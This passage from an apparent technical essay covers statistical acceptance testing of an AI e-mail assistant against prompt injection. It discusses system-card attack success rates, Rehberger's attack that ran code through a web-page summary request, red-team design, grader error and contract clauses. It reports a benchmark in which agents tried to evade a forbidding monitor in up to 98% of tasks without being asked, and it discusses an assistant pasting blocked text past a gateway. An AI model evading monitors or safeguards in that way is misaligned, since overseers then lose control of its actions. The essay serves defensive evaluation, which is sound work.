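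Less than two weeks after the change took effect, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), tested the 0.00% result with an adapted, targeted attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The user made an ordinary request, to summarise a web page, and the attack succeeded if Rehberger's code ran on the user's computer. Rehberger reported success rates of 60 to 80% on a small sample. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, one attack worked in three out of five runs, and two versions of another worked in three and four out of five.

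Three successes in five runs are enough to put that attack's success rate above 19% at 95% confidence, as long as Rehberger had finished developing it before counting. Every interpretation of the 720 runs gives an upper bound below 19%. The two results are consistent because that bound applies only to the population from which testers drew the scenarios, and Rehberger's attack wasn't in it.

This attack may belong to a different category. Willison (2026), crediting a reader, wrote that it isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction hidden in the web page. Willison called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings produce the harm. Testing more scenarios of the original kind would have tightened the bound but wouldn't have helped the testers find this attack.

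The company's clause has a similar gap. Item 1 counts a failure when "text in an incoming message" causes a leak, so a supplier could argue that a leak caused by the structure of an attached file doesn't count. The item should cover anything an outsider can place where the assistant will open it. Willison also reports, from Rehberger's post, that in a few runs Claude detected the harmful process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The definition of failure has to include such runs, even though the model detected the problem.

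Anthropic's announcement contains two other error rates for auto mode, and all of them can be correct:

| Test | Attacks | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 72 scenarios developed against an older model, ten runs each | 0 of 720 |
| Study with paid testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions | 116 of 1,053 (11%) |
| Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | Synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions | 7% |
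| Rehberger | One attack, and two versions of another, developed against this product | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 |

In the study with paid testers and in Apollo's test, the classifier had to judge an action that was already harmful. In Trajectory Labs' test, the attack first had to fool the model, which it almost never did. A supplier could quote any of the first three rows as the failure rate of its safeguard. The paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The earlier assumption that the company's employees would approve only one hostile forward in ten therefore looks optimistic.

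According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. It held that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with publicising a 0.00% rate. Crosley thinks Anthropic's position is honest but that the number should never have been marketed as a property of the product. A buyer can avoid this dispute by having the supplier state in the contract whether its promises include the safeguard. If they don't, the safeguard's test results shouldn't count towards p*.

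### Attack success rates in system cards

AI companies publish a system card, a document describing their tests, with most new models. Anthropic's cards often give the success rate of prompt injection after a stated number of attempts, which is the form a requirement with an attempt budget needs. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Figures for later models appear in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview; Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's review of the card for Claude Fable 5; and The Decoder, which reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

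| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical desktop, no extra safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, 19 scenarios | 1, 100 | 0.1%, near zero |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
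| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Almost every row has a different test, so the last column can't be read as a trend, and only results from the same test can safely be compared. On the benchmark in the bottom row, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the coding test, it fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

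Some figures are hard to interpret even on their own. The 0.41% for Fable 5 could be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts did. The second reading would require at least 241 scenarios, so the figure is probably per attempt. If attempts were independent, a 0.41% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A buyer who mistook one measure for the other could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

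The desktop figures for Opus 4.6 may come from only 14 scenarios, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. If so, the entire measured benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios.

The result can also depend on safeguards. The Decoder points out that Opus 5's rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios holds only with auto mode on. A company that uses the model through its own software, without Anthropic's safeguards, can't rely on that figure.

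Comparing companies requires a test that one outside party runs on all of them. In the Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate after a hundred attempts was 63% against Claude Opus 4.5, 87.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 92% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are a year old. Trajectory Labs' more recent test includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03% without it. However, Anthropic paid for that test and notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out. The overall rate of 5.83% represents 42 successes in 720 runs, which could come from 42 scenarios that worked once each or from five that worked nearly every time. A buyer worried about attackers reusing what works would want to know which.

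Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review of one card, concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. The reviewers saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. System cards can help the company decide which suppliers to invite, but the acceptance test has to use the company's own attack classes, settings and budget.

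### Predicting a hundred attempts from ten

Tests with many attempts are expensive, so a supplier may measure a few and extrapolate. Since the formula for repeated tries gives too high a figure when scenarios differ, a better model lets the success rate p vary between them. The average chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over scenarios. The difficulty is that a few attempts reveal very little about how p varies.

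Suppose a tester knows only the attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 after one attempt (4.7%) and ten attempts (33.6%). One possible explanation is that p varies smoothly across scenarios, following a beta distribution. Another is that attacks never work in 39% of the scenarios and succeed 7.7% of the time in the rest. Both explanations fit the two known rates, but they predict very different rates after more attempts.

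| Attempts | All scenarios equally easy | Success rate varies smoothly | Some scenarios immune | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% | 61% | 63% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 61% | |

The model with immune scenarios comes closest at 100 attempts, but nobody could have known that from the first two rows. Its 61% for 1,000 attempts is also risky to rely on, because a scenario that resists every attack in the test suite may fall to a new one. The company should use the full attempt budget in the acceptance test wherever it has the resources. If it has to extrapolate, it should use the most pessimistic model that fits the data.

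### Effort to the first success

Reliability engineers often describe a machine by its mean time to failure. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed a similar measure for security that replaces time with the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. Elapsed time is a poor measure of security because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Effort can include working hours, money, equipment and skill, which are difficult to combine into one number.

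If every hour of work has the same chance of producing a breach, the probability of no breach in E hours is e^(−E/μ), where μ is the mean effort to a breach. If testers spend a total of 300 hours and find nothing, the 95% lower bound on μ is 300/3.0, or about 100 hours. An attacker of the same ability who spends ten hours then has at most about a 10% chance of success.

It is doubtful that human attackers have a constant chance of success per hour, since they may achieve nothing for a week and then have an idea that works immediately. The assumption is more reasonable for an automated attack that keeps generating new e-mails. Computing costs are also easier to compare between tests than the hours of different experts.

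One advantage of an effort measure over a rate is that the company can compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose finding an attack costs $5,000 and a stolen document is worth $1,000. The attacker loses $4,000 if the attack works only once, but starts to profit with the sixth document if it keeps working. The attacker reaches that point sooner if the attack also works on other customers' documents. An effort requirement therefore has to cover reuse as well as the first success.

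The effort an attack takes can also drop suddenly, because once someone publishes a working attack, others need only copy it. Tools reduce the effort too. Rehberger, for example, had ChatGPT write part of the code for the August test. A requirement based on attacker effort should have an expiry date, and should lapse early if a working attack becomes public.

### The best guess in a defined set

When the attacker's options form a defined set of guesses, statistical methods can address the worst case directly. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, illustrate this with a password system, whose owner wants to limit the success of the best single guess:

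max over guesses g of P(password = g) ≤ λ

Suppose a million passwords are possible and 1% of users choose "123456". A random guess succeeds once in a million tries on average, but the best guess, "123456", succeeds once in a hundred. A test that averaged over guesses would make the system look 10,000 times safer than it is.

Ahmadian and Torfah's method requires running the system but not inspecting its internals. It estimates the probability that a given guess succeeds from repeated runs, using Hoeffding's inequality to determine how many are needed. Getting within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. The method then uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the sampled guesses to the best guess in the whole set. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

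The same framework covers an attacker who learns something about the secret before guessing. Suppose users choose among four passwords 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The best guess succeeds 40% of the time. If the login page reveals whether the password is long or short, and the 40% and 10% passwords are the short ones, the attacker can guess the 40% password after seeing "short" and the 30% password after seeing "long", and succeed 70% of the time. Each refusal from an e-mail assistant may similarly help the attacker choose the next message.

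Extreme value theory works when the largest values in a sample carry information about still larger ones, as big floods in the record do about bigger floods. But if one e-mail in 20,000 always works and the rest never do, a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly contain only e-mails that fail. Ahmadian and Torfah evaluated their method on information leaks in programs, where the set of guesses is much easier to define than the set of hostile e-mails.

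The company could avoid the extrapolation by testing every e-mail in a small enough set, such as the 15,000 different e-mails that the program generates. Running each one 299 times would take about 4.5 million runs, which an automated test could manage. The plan would have to allow some failures, because an assistant that leaked once in 100,000 runs would still leak about 45 times. A pass would put an upper limit on the success rate of the most effective of the 15,000 e-mails, but not on that of an e-mail somebody wrote by hand.

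### Expert red teams

The tiger teams that Anderson distrusted, now usually called red teams, can invent attacks that are in no test set. The company needs these attacks most, and a random sample can't provide them.

A failed red-team exercise is very weak statistical evidence of security, though. If one team finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another equally able team would succeed is 95%. If two teams find nothing, the bound is 78%, and it takes 59 such teams to bring it below 5%. The thousands of e-mails a team sends don't lower the bound much, because they come from the same few people with the same ideas. But one attack that works repeatedly is enough to show that the worst-case requirement isn't met.

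Red teams are therefore most useful for finding attacks that the supplier can defend against and the company can add to its tests. In the two-week exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, along with recommendations. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

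A red team should also check what the component does when a safeguard blocks its task. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks, each requiring an operation that a monitor forbids. The agents knew about the monitor, and nobody asked them to evade it. Given three attempts, they tried to get around it in up to 98% of tasks and succeeded in up to 88%. If the gateway blocks an attachment, the company's assistant might paste the document's text into the message instead, so an ordinary request could get the text past the gateway without any attacker.

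Red-team results are comparable if the contract fixes the time limit, the team's access, and what counts as a success. If an assistant fails purely at random on 1% of e-mails, a team that tries 1,000 will see about ten leaks, none of which an attacker could reuse. If the team then runs each of those ten e-mails ten more times and counts one as a reusable attack only if it causes at least two further leaks, the chance of wrongly counting any of them is only about 4%.

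The company can add these terms to its clause:

> 8. In item 1, "text in an incoming message" includes the content and structure of attachments, linked pages and anything else an outsider can place where the assistant will open it.
>
> 9. Before acceptance, two teams chosen by the company separately attack the configuration in Annex C for ten working days each, with the knowledge and access described in item 4. They record every attempt and the hours and money they spend.
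>
> 10. If an e-mail causes a failure, the teams run it ten more times in new sessions. If it causes at least two further failures, it is a reusable attack, and the company does not accept the assistant until the supplier has changed the configuration.
>
> 11. The company adds each reusable attack to Annex A as a new class. It tests the changed configuration under the acceptance plan, using variations of the attack that the supplier has not seen.

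## Targets too low to test and graders that make mistakes

The company's acceptance plan tests the assistant alone, against a limit of 1 in 100. The whole system, including the mail gateway, has to stay within 1 in 10,000. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take 29,956 hostile e-mails without a leak. At 1,000 e-mails a day, the test would last a month. The agreed population of 20,000 e-mails would also have to grow, since each e-mail should run only once. If a person needs two minutes to decide whether a run ended in a leak, grading would take about 1,000 hours.

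The company could probably manage this if it left most of the grading to a program. Other targets are too low to test even with perfect grading. Testing whether a system meets aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

### The case against measuring very low rates

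In 1993, two pairs of researchers explained why nobody could demonstrate such rates for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined the methods that engineers hoped would shorten the test.

One was to extrapolate from the debugging record. The failure rate falls each time programmers remove a bug, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to those falls. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. But to keep the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight below 10^-9, flight software that handles ten inputs a second can fail on only about 3 in 10^15 of them. Even if the failure rate kept following the curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures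 less often than the one before.

Engineers also hoped that redundancy would help. If three separately written programs vote, each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, then at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10^12. Knight and Leveson had already found that such programs share mistakes. Butler and Finelli added that no practical test could justify assuming independence. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a rate of 3 failures in 10^10 hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

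Butler and Finelli found an exception, which they set aside because it rarely applies to real-time control. If a system receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test, a short test can cover years of operation. An e-mail assistant is much closer to this exception than to flight software. The company expects 1,000 hostile e-mails a year and can test that many in a day, so its month of testing would cover 30 years of attacks.

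Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after examining the limits of evidence from testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but the claims still fell short of some requirements by several orders of magnitude. A society that still wants a system with such a requirement can deploy it with limited confidence or weaken the requirement. They argued that it should treat this choice as a decision about acceptable risk.

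Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some engineers rejected probabilities for software faults as a temptation to self-delusion. Others argued that since nobody could demonstrate 10^-9, regulators were right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful. They also denied other authors' claim that they had set a universal limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. The level testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

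Faster computers had meanwhile made long simulated tests practical. The doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is correct. The company's grading program is an oracle.

### Testing the layers separately

The shortcut that needs the fewest tests is to test each layer separately and multiply the failure rates. If the assistant's failures and the missing labels are independent, the company needs to test only 150 hostile e-mails and 150 confidential documents. If the assistant issues no send command and every document has its label, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that both layers fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000 hostile e-mails.

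If the two layers don't fail independently, the same 300 results support a limit of only about 1 in 100, and a short test of the layers together can't show that they are independent. If they fail together on 1 in 1,000 e-mails, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000, they still have a 74% chance of getting through 300 joint trials without a leak.

### Counting earlier evidence

A new version of a product usually has a history, and Bayesian inference lets testers use it. Before the test, they assign a probability to each possible failure rate. Statisticians call these probabilities a prior, and testers update them with the results. But few people have beliefs detailed enough to specify a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews, requires only a few stated beliefs.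 It considers every prior that fits them and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

For example, the company might be 90% sure, from experience with the previous version, that the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 hostile e-mails. It wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, because a system barely over the limit is the hardest bad one to detect. After n trials without a leak, the company's confidence is at least

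0.9(1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)^n]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 trials, instead of the 29,956 the ordinary test requires. But a system that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 e-mails would handle 8,300 without a leak 44% of the time, so most of the confidence comes from the initial belief. If the company had been only 50% sure at the start, it would have needed about 32,700 clean trials, more than the ordinary test.

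Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst case for a different quantity, the probability that the software will run without failure. In the example with a 90% belief, the worst-case probability is about 98.6% for the next 1,000 hostile e-mails.

The method is conservative about what the assessor leaves unstated, but it takes the stated 90% as given. If the supplier has since replaced the model, or attackers have found a new technique, the previous version's record may not justify that belief, and a clean test of 8,300 e-mails could easily fail to reveal the mistake.

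### Making rare failures common

Testers can also make failures more frequent and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 runs, and testers alter the model to give one in 10% of runs. In 500 runs, they see about 50 harmful answers. Each is 1,000 times as likely as in the original model, so they count it as a thousandth of a failure. The total is about 0.05 failures in 500 runs, or 1 in 10,000.

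In practice, each answer x needs its own weight, which is its probability under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered model, q(x). For k runs, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to five open models and 313 harmful requests. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but used at most a tenth as many samples. Ordinary sampling also showed that a single try can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token,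 but when it chose tokens randomly, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

The method works only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose half of a model's leaks happen when it paraphrases a document, but the altered model almost always copies documents word for word. A sample of 500 runs would probably contain no paraphrased leaks, so the estimate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

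The check against ordinary sampling is also weakest at low failure rates, where the method is most useful. If a request fails 1 time in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which ordinary sampling found none. One of their estimates is 5 in 10^12, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

Even an accurate estimate applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but it was 19%, about 200,000 times higher, with the rewording most likely to get one. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to reliably forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But both groups came from the same population, and the company can't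 be sure that future attackers' e-mails will come from the population it tested. It also couldn't apply the method to a hosted assistant itself, because the method alters the model, which requires access to its weights.

Another technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Testers start with many random cases, keep the tenth that come closest to failing, and make slightly varied copies of them. They then keep the closest tenth of the copies, and so on. If it takes six rounds to reach failures, the estimated rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

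Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried this on the internal activations of very small models, with one to four layers. The event was the model choosing a particular token in response to random input, and its probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, but that many inputs produce only about four occurrences of an event with a probability of 10^-9.

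The methods erred in different directions. Two searched for input texts that triggered the event, but often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A third split recorded activations into two parts and recombined them as if the parts were independent. Its estimates tended to be too high. They were less biased than those of the other two methods but varied more, and were sometimes far too low because the distribution it assumed for the activations didn't match their real extremes.

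Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on how heavily they penalised low estimates. A buyer should penalise them heavily, because a low estimate can lead to accepting a dangerous component, while a high one usually leads to more testing. A leak from the e-mail assistant also involves many tokens and several tool calls, so success with single tokens in tiny models is only a first step toward estimating how likely such a leak is.

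### Extrapolating from scores

RoMA, the estimator that Levy and Perl propose for certification, extrapolates from near misses. It generates random variations of an input that a classifier handles correctly and, for each one, records the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong answer. It then uses the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, RoMA rescales them with the Box-Cox transformation and checks again. It uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a score would cross the threshold for an error.

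Suppose the scores average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error occurs above 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. A test of a thousand variations could produce this estimate even if none of them scored near 0.50.

The result therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. It would be wrong if, for example, one variation in 10,000 triggered a separate fault by turning an ordinary word into a command. A sample of 1,000 variations would miss that fault 90% of the time. The scores in the sample could pass the normality check, and RoMA would report a rate 100,000 times too low.

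Levy and Perl report that when testers feed language models text with random typing errors, the scores often fail the normality check even after the transformation. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, though the estimates can still be close. In one comparison, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61% and 93.84%. An error of 0.17 percentage points matters little when the failure rate is above 5%, but it is 17 times the company's limit of 0.01%.

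When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every variation, which quickly becomes impractical, or narrowing the certificate to a kind of variation whose scores are normally distributed, such as replacing words with synonyms. The narrower certificate may be valid, but an attacker can still send the inputs it leaves out.

An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many starting inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For the 10^-9 target in Levy and Perl's braking example, keeping that margin to 10^-9 at 99% confidence would take more than 2 × 10^18 starting images. The formula makes it easy to calculate in advance how many inputs are needed, as they point out, but here the number is impractically large.

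For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company should run the direct test on the complete system. The estimators are more useful to the supplier for finding weak spots and comparing versions during development.

### When the grader is wrong

A text search can find a planted account number in an outgoing message, but it may miss one that the assistant has translated, encoded or paraphrased. The company might therefore use a language model as the grader. Suppose this grader flags 90% of real leaks, its catch rate, and clears 99% of runs without a leak, so that its false-alarm rate is 1%. If the assistant leaks on 1% of hostile e-mails, 10,000 runs give these results on average:

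| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No leak | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The measured leak rate is 1.89%, and more than half of the flagged runs are false alarms. An assistant that never leaked would still have a measured rate of 1%, so it would fail the 299-trial plan, which allows no failures, 95% of the time. The company's plan of 720 trials with two permitted failures would reject it about 97.5% of the time, because it counts false alarms as leaks.

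If the grader's error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true rate. With a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, a component with a true failure rate p has a measured rate of

q = cp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which its authors published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

For the e-mail assistant, this is (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0089 / 0.89, or 1%.

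The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when failures are rare. These are the corrected values for a measured rate of 1.89% and a catch rate of 90%:

| Grader's false-alarm rate | Corrected leak rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.55% |
| 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 1.5% | 0.44% |

An error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can therefore change whether the assistant appears to meet its limit. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a point would take about 38,000 hand-graded runs, more than the direct test of the whole system. Errors in the catch rate have less effect here. If the catch rate were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected leak rate would be 1.13%.

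The grader's error rates can also vary with the attack. A grader that reliably recognises copied text may miss encoded text, and a hostile e-mail that takes over the assistant may also mislead a grader that reads it. The company should measure both rates separately for each attack class.

### Calibrating a grader on a small hand-graded set

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that allows for uncertainty about the grader. People and the grading model first grade the same small random sample of the component's outputs. Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives estimates of c and f. The model then grades a much larger sample alone, and the component passes if the share of flagged outputs is below a cut-off.

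To find the cut-off, the method first calculates what the grader would report for a component exactly at the limit p*:

q* = f + (c − f)p*

It then subtracts a margin for chance. At 95% confidence, the cut-off is

q* − 1.645 × √[q*(1 − q*)/N + p*² · c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − p*)² · f(1 − f)/n₀]

where N is the number of outputs that only the model grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the hand-graded sample. The terms under the root reflect chance in the large sample, uncertainty about the catch rate and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

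Suppose people grade 1,010 of the assistant's runs and find ten leaks. The model flags nine of those ten runs and ten of the other 1,000, then grades 10,000 new runs on its own. At a 1% limit, q* is 1.89% and the cut-off is 1.31%, so the assistant passes if the model flags at most 130 of the new runs. The cut-off would be 1.67% if the company knew the model's error rates exactly instead of having to estimate them. Most of the difference comes from estimating the false-alarm rate.

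Feng and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with a 25% limit, 100 hand-graded outputs and 10,000 that only the model graded. They then had Llama models grade small classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, as well as the responses of a chatbot, Alpaca-7B. The chance of accepting a component above the limit stayed at about the intended 5%. Compared with a test that used only the hand-graded sample, the method accepted good components more often when the graders were accurate, but did worse when they were poor.

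Prediction-powered inference, a rival approach, usually accepted good components even more often. It starts from the failure rate in the hand-graded sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rates in the large and small samples. If the grader flags a higher share of outputs in the large sample, the small one probably contained too few failures by chance, so the estimate goes up. Feng and colleagues prefer their own method for certification because it shows how good the grader is and helps testers choose a better one.

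They also derive the condition under which their method beats direct hand grading. For large samples, it does so only if

(c − f)² > [p*² · c(1 − c)/p + (1 − p*)² · f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

A grader that catches 90% of leaks and has a 1% false-alarm rate easily meets the condition when the limit is 25% and the true failure rate is 15%, since the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.35. With a 1% limit and a true rate of 0.5%, the right side rises to 2.3, and the same grader makes the test worse. To meet the condition, it would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. If the true rate were 0.1%, it would have to catch more than 99% of leaks even if it never raised a false alarm.

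The company would therefore do better to use its 1,010 hand-graded runs as an ordinary acceptance test, which could allow four failures. An assistant with a true leak rate of 0.5% would pass that test 43% of the time, compared with about 33% under the combined method, even though the combined method uses 10,000 more runs.

The method's statistics are also less reliable when failures are rare. The 5% risk is approximate, and its error shrinks only as the samples grow, including the sample of hand-graded failures. If the assistant leaks on 0.1% of e-mails, 1,000 hand-graded runs contain one leak on average, which is too few to estimate a catch rate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest replacing the normal approximation with exact bounds such as Clopper-Pearson. They also warn against choosing the grader with the same data used to calibrate it, because doing so could make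 the grader look better than it is.

### Grading rules for the e-mail assistant

The company can avoid most of these difficulties by having people check every run that the grader flags. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the test of 29,956 e-mails would produce about 300 false alarms. Checking those would take ten hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole set. If the people checking judge them correctly, no false alarm counts against the assistant.

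To detect a grader that misses too many leaks, the company can mix known leaks into the runs, ideally real ones from the red teams' records. If it adds 29, a grader that catches 90% of leaks has a 5% chance of catching them all, while one that catches 99% has a 75% chance. This check works only if the known leaks are as hard to recognise as new ones, so a set of copied account numbers would not be enough.

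If the grader misses any known leak, people have to grade the whole class. A slightly weak grader may still find all 29 by luck and then miss a real leak, but 20 extra runs per class are enough to keep the buyer's risk for each test within 2.5%. The company can add these terms to its clause:

> 12. A program may grade the test runs, but a person checks every run that it flags, and only leaks that the person confirms count as failures.
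>
> 13. The acceptance test has 740 runs in each attack class instead of 720 and still allows at most two failures. The company mixes in 29 more runs that it knows contain leaks of the kinds expected in that class, without identifying them to the program. If the program clears any of the 29, people grade every run in the class.

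## Finding and proving a violation after acceptance

Suppose the assistant has passed its acceptance test, and three months later a hostile e-mail causes it to send out a confidential draft. The supplier correctly points out that the contract allows failures on up to 1% of hostile e-mails and that one failure doesn't show a higher rate. The company expects 1,000 hostile e-mails a year, so even an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail about once a year.

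Proving a breach of a limit on a failure rate takes many trials, whereas one leak would be enough if the contract said "never". The contract therefore has to state in advance which trials count and how many failures are too many. Otherwise, after any bad week, the company can claim a breach and the supplier can attribute the leaks to bad luck.

### A test that stays valid whenever one looks

The acceptance plan fixes the number of trials beforehand, but monitoring has no fixed end, and the company wants to know as soon as the assistant gets worse. If the company recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every e-mail and declares a breach once the whole interval lies above 1%, each recalculation adds another chance of a false alarm.

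Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. If they use the usual 5% cut-off at every check, the risk of a false positive is 8% with two checks, 14% with five and 37% with 100, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 53% for 1,000 checks, and a false positive becomes certain if the checks never stop. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that an ordinary test repeated after every new observation of a language-model grader raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

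An ordinary confidence interval is reliable only at a sample size chosen in advance, so the company needs a monitor that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor this way. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains how to build tests with this guarantee from bets.

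Suppose the company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on every hostile e-mail against the claim that the assistant fails at most 1% of the time. It bets as if the true rate were 5%. A failure is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so it multiplies the money by 5. A trial without a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × (0.05/0.01) + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

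so the company can't expect to gain, and at any lower rate it can expect to lose. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. If the company raises the alarm at $20, an assistant that meets its limit has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each failure adds ln 5, or 1.609, to the evidence, each success subtracts 0.041, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln 20, or 2.996. Three failures add 4.83, which is enough to reach that threshold even with 44 successes. If the total starts at zero, three failures within 47 trials therefore trigger the alarm.

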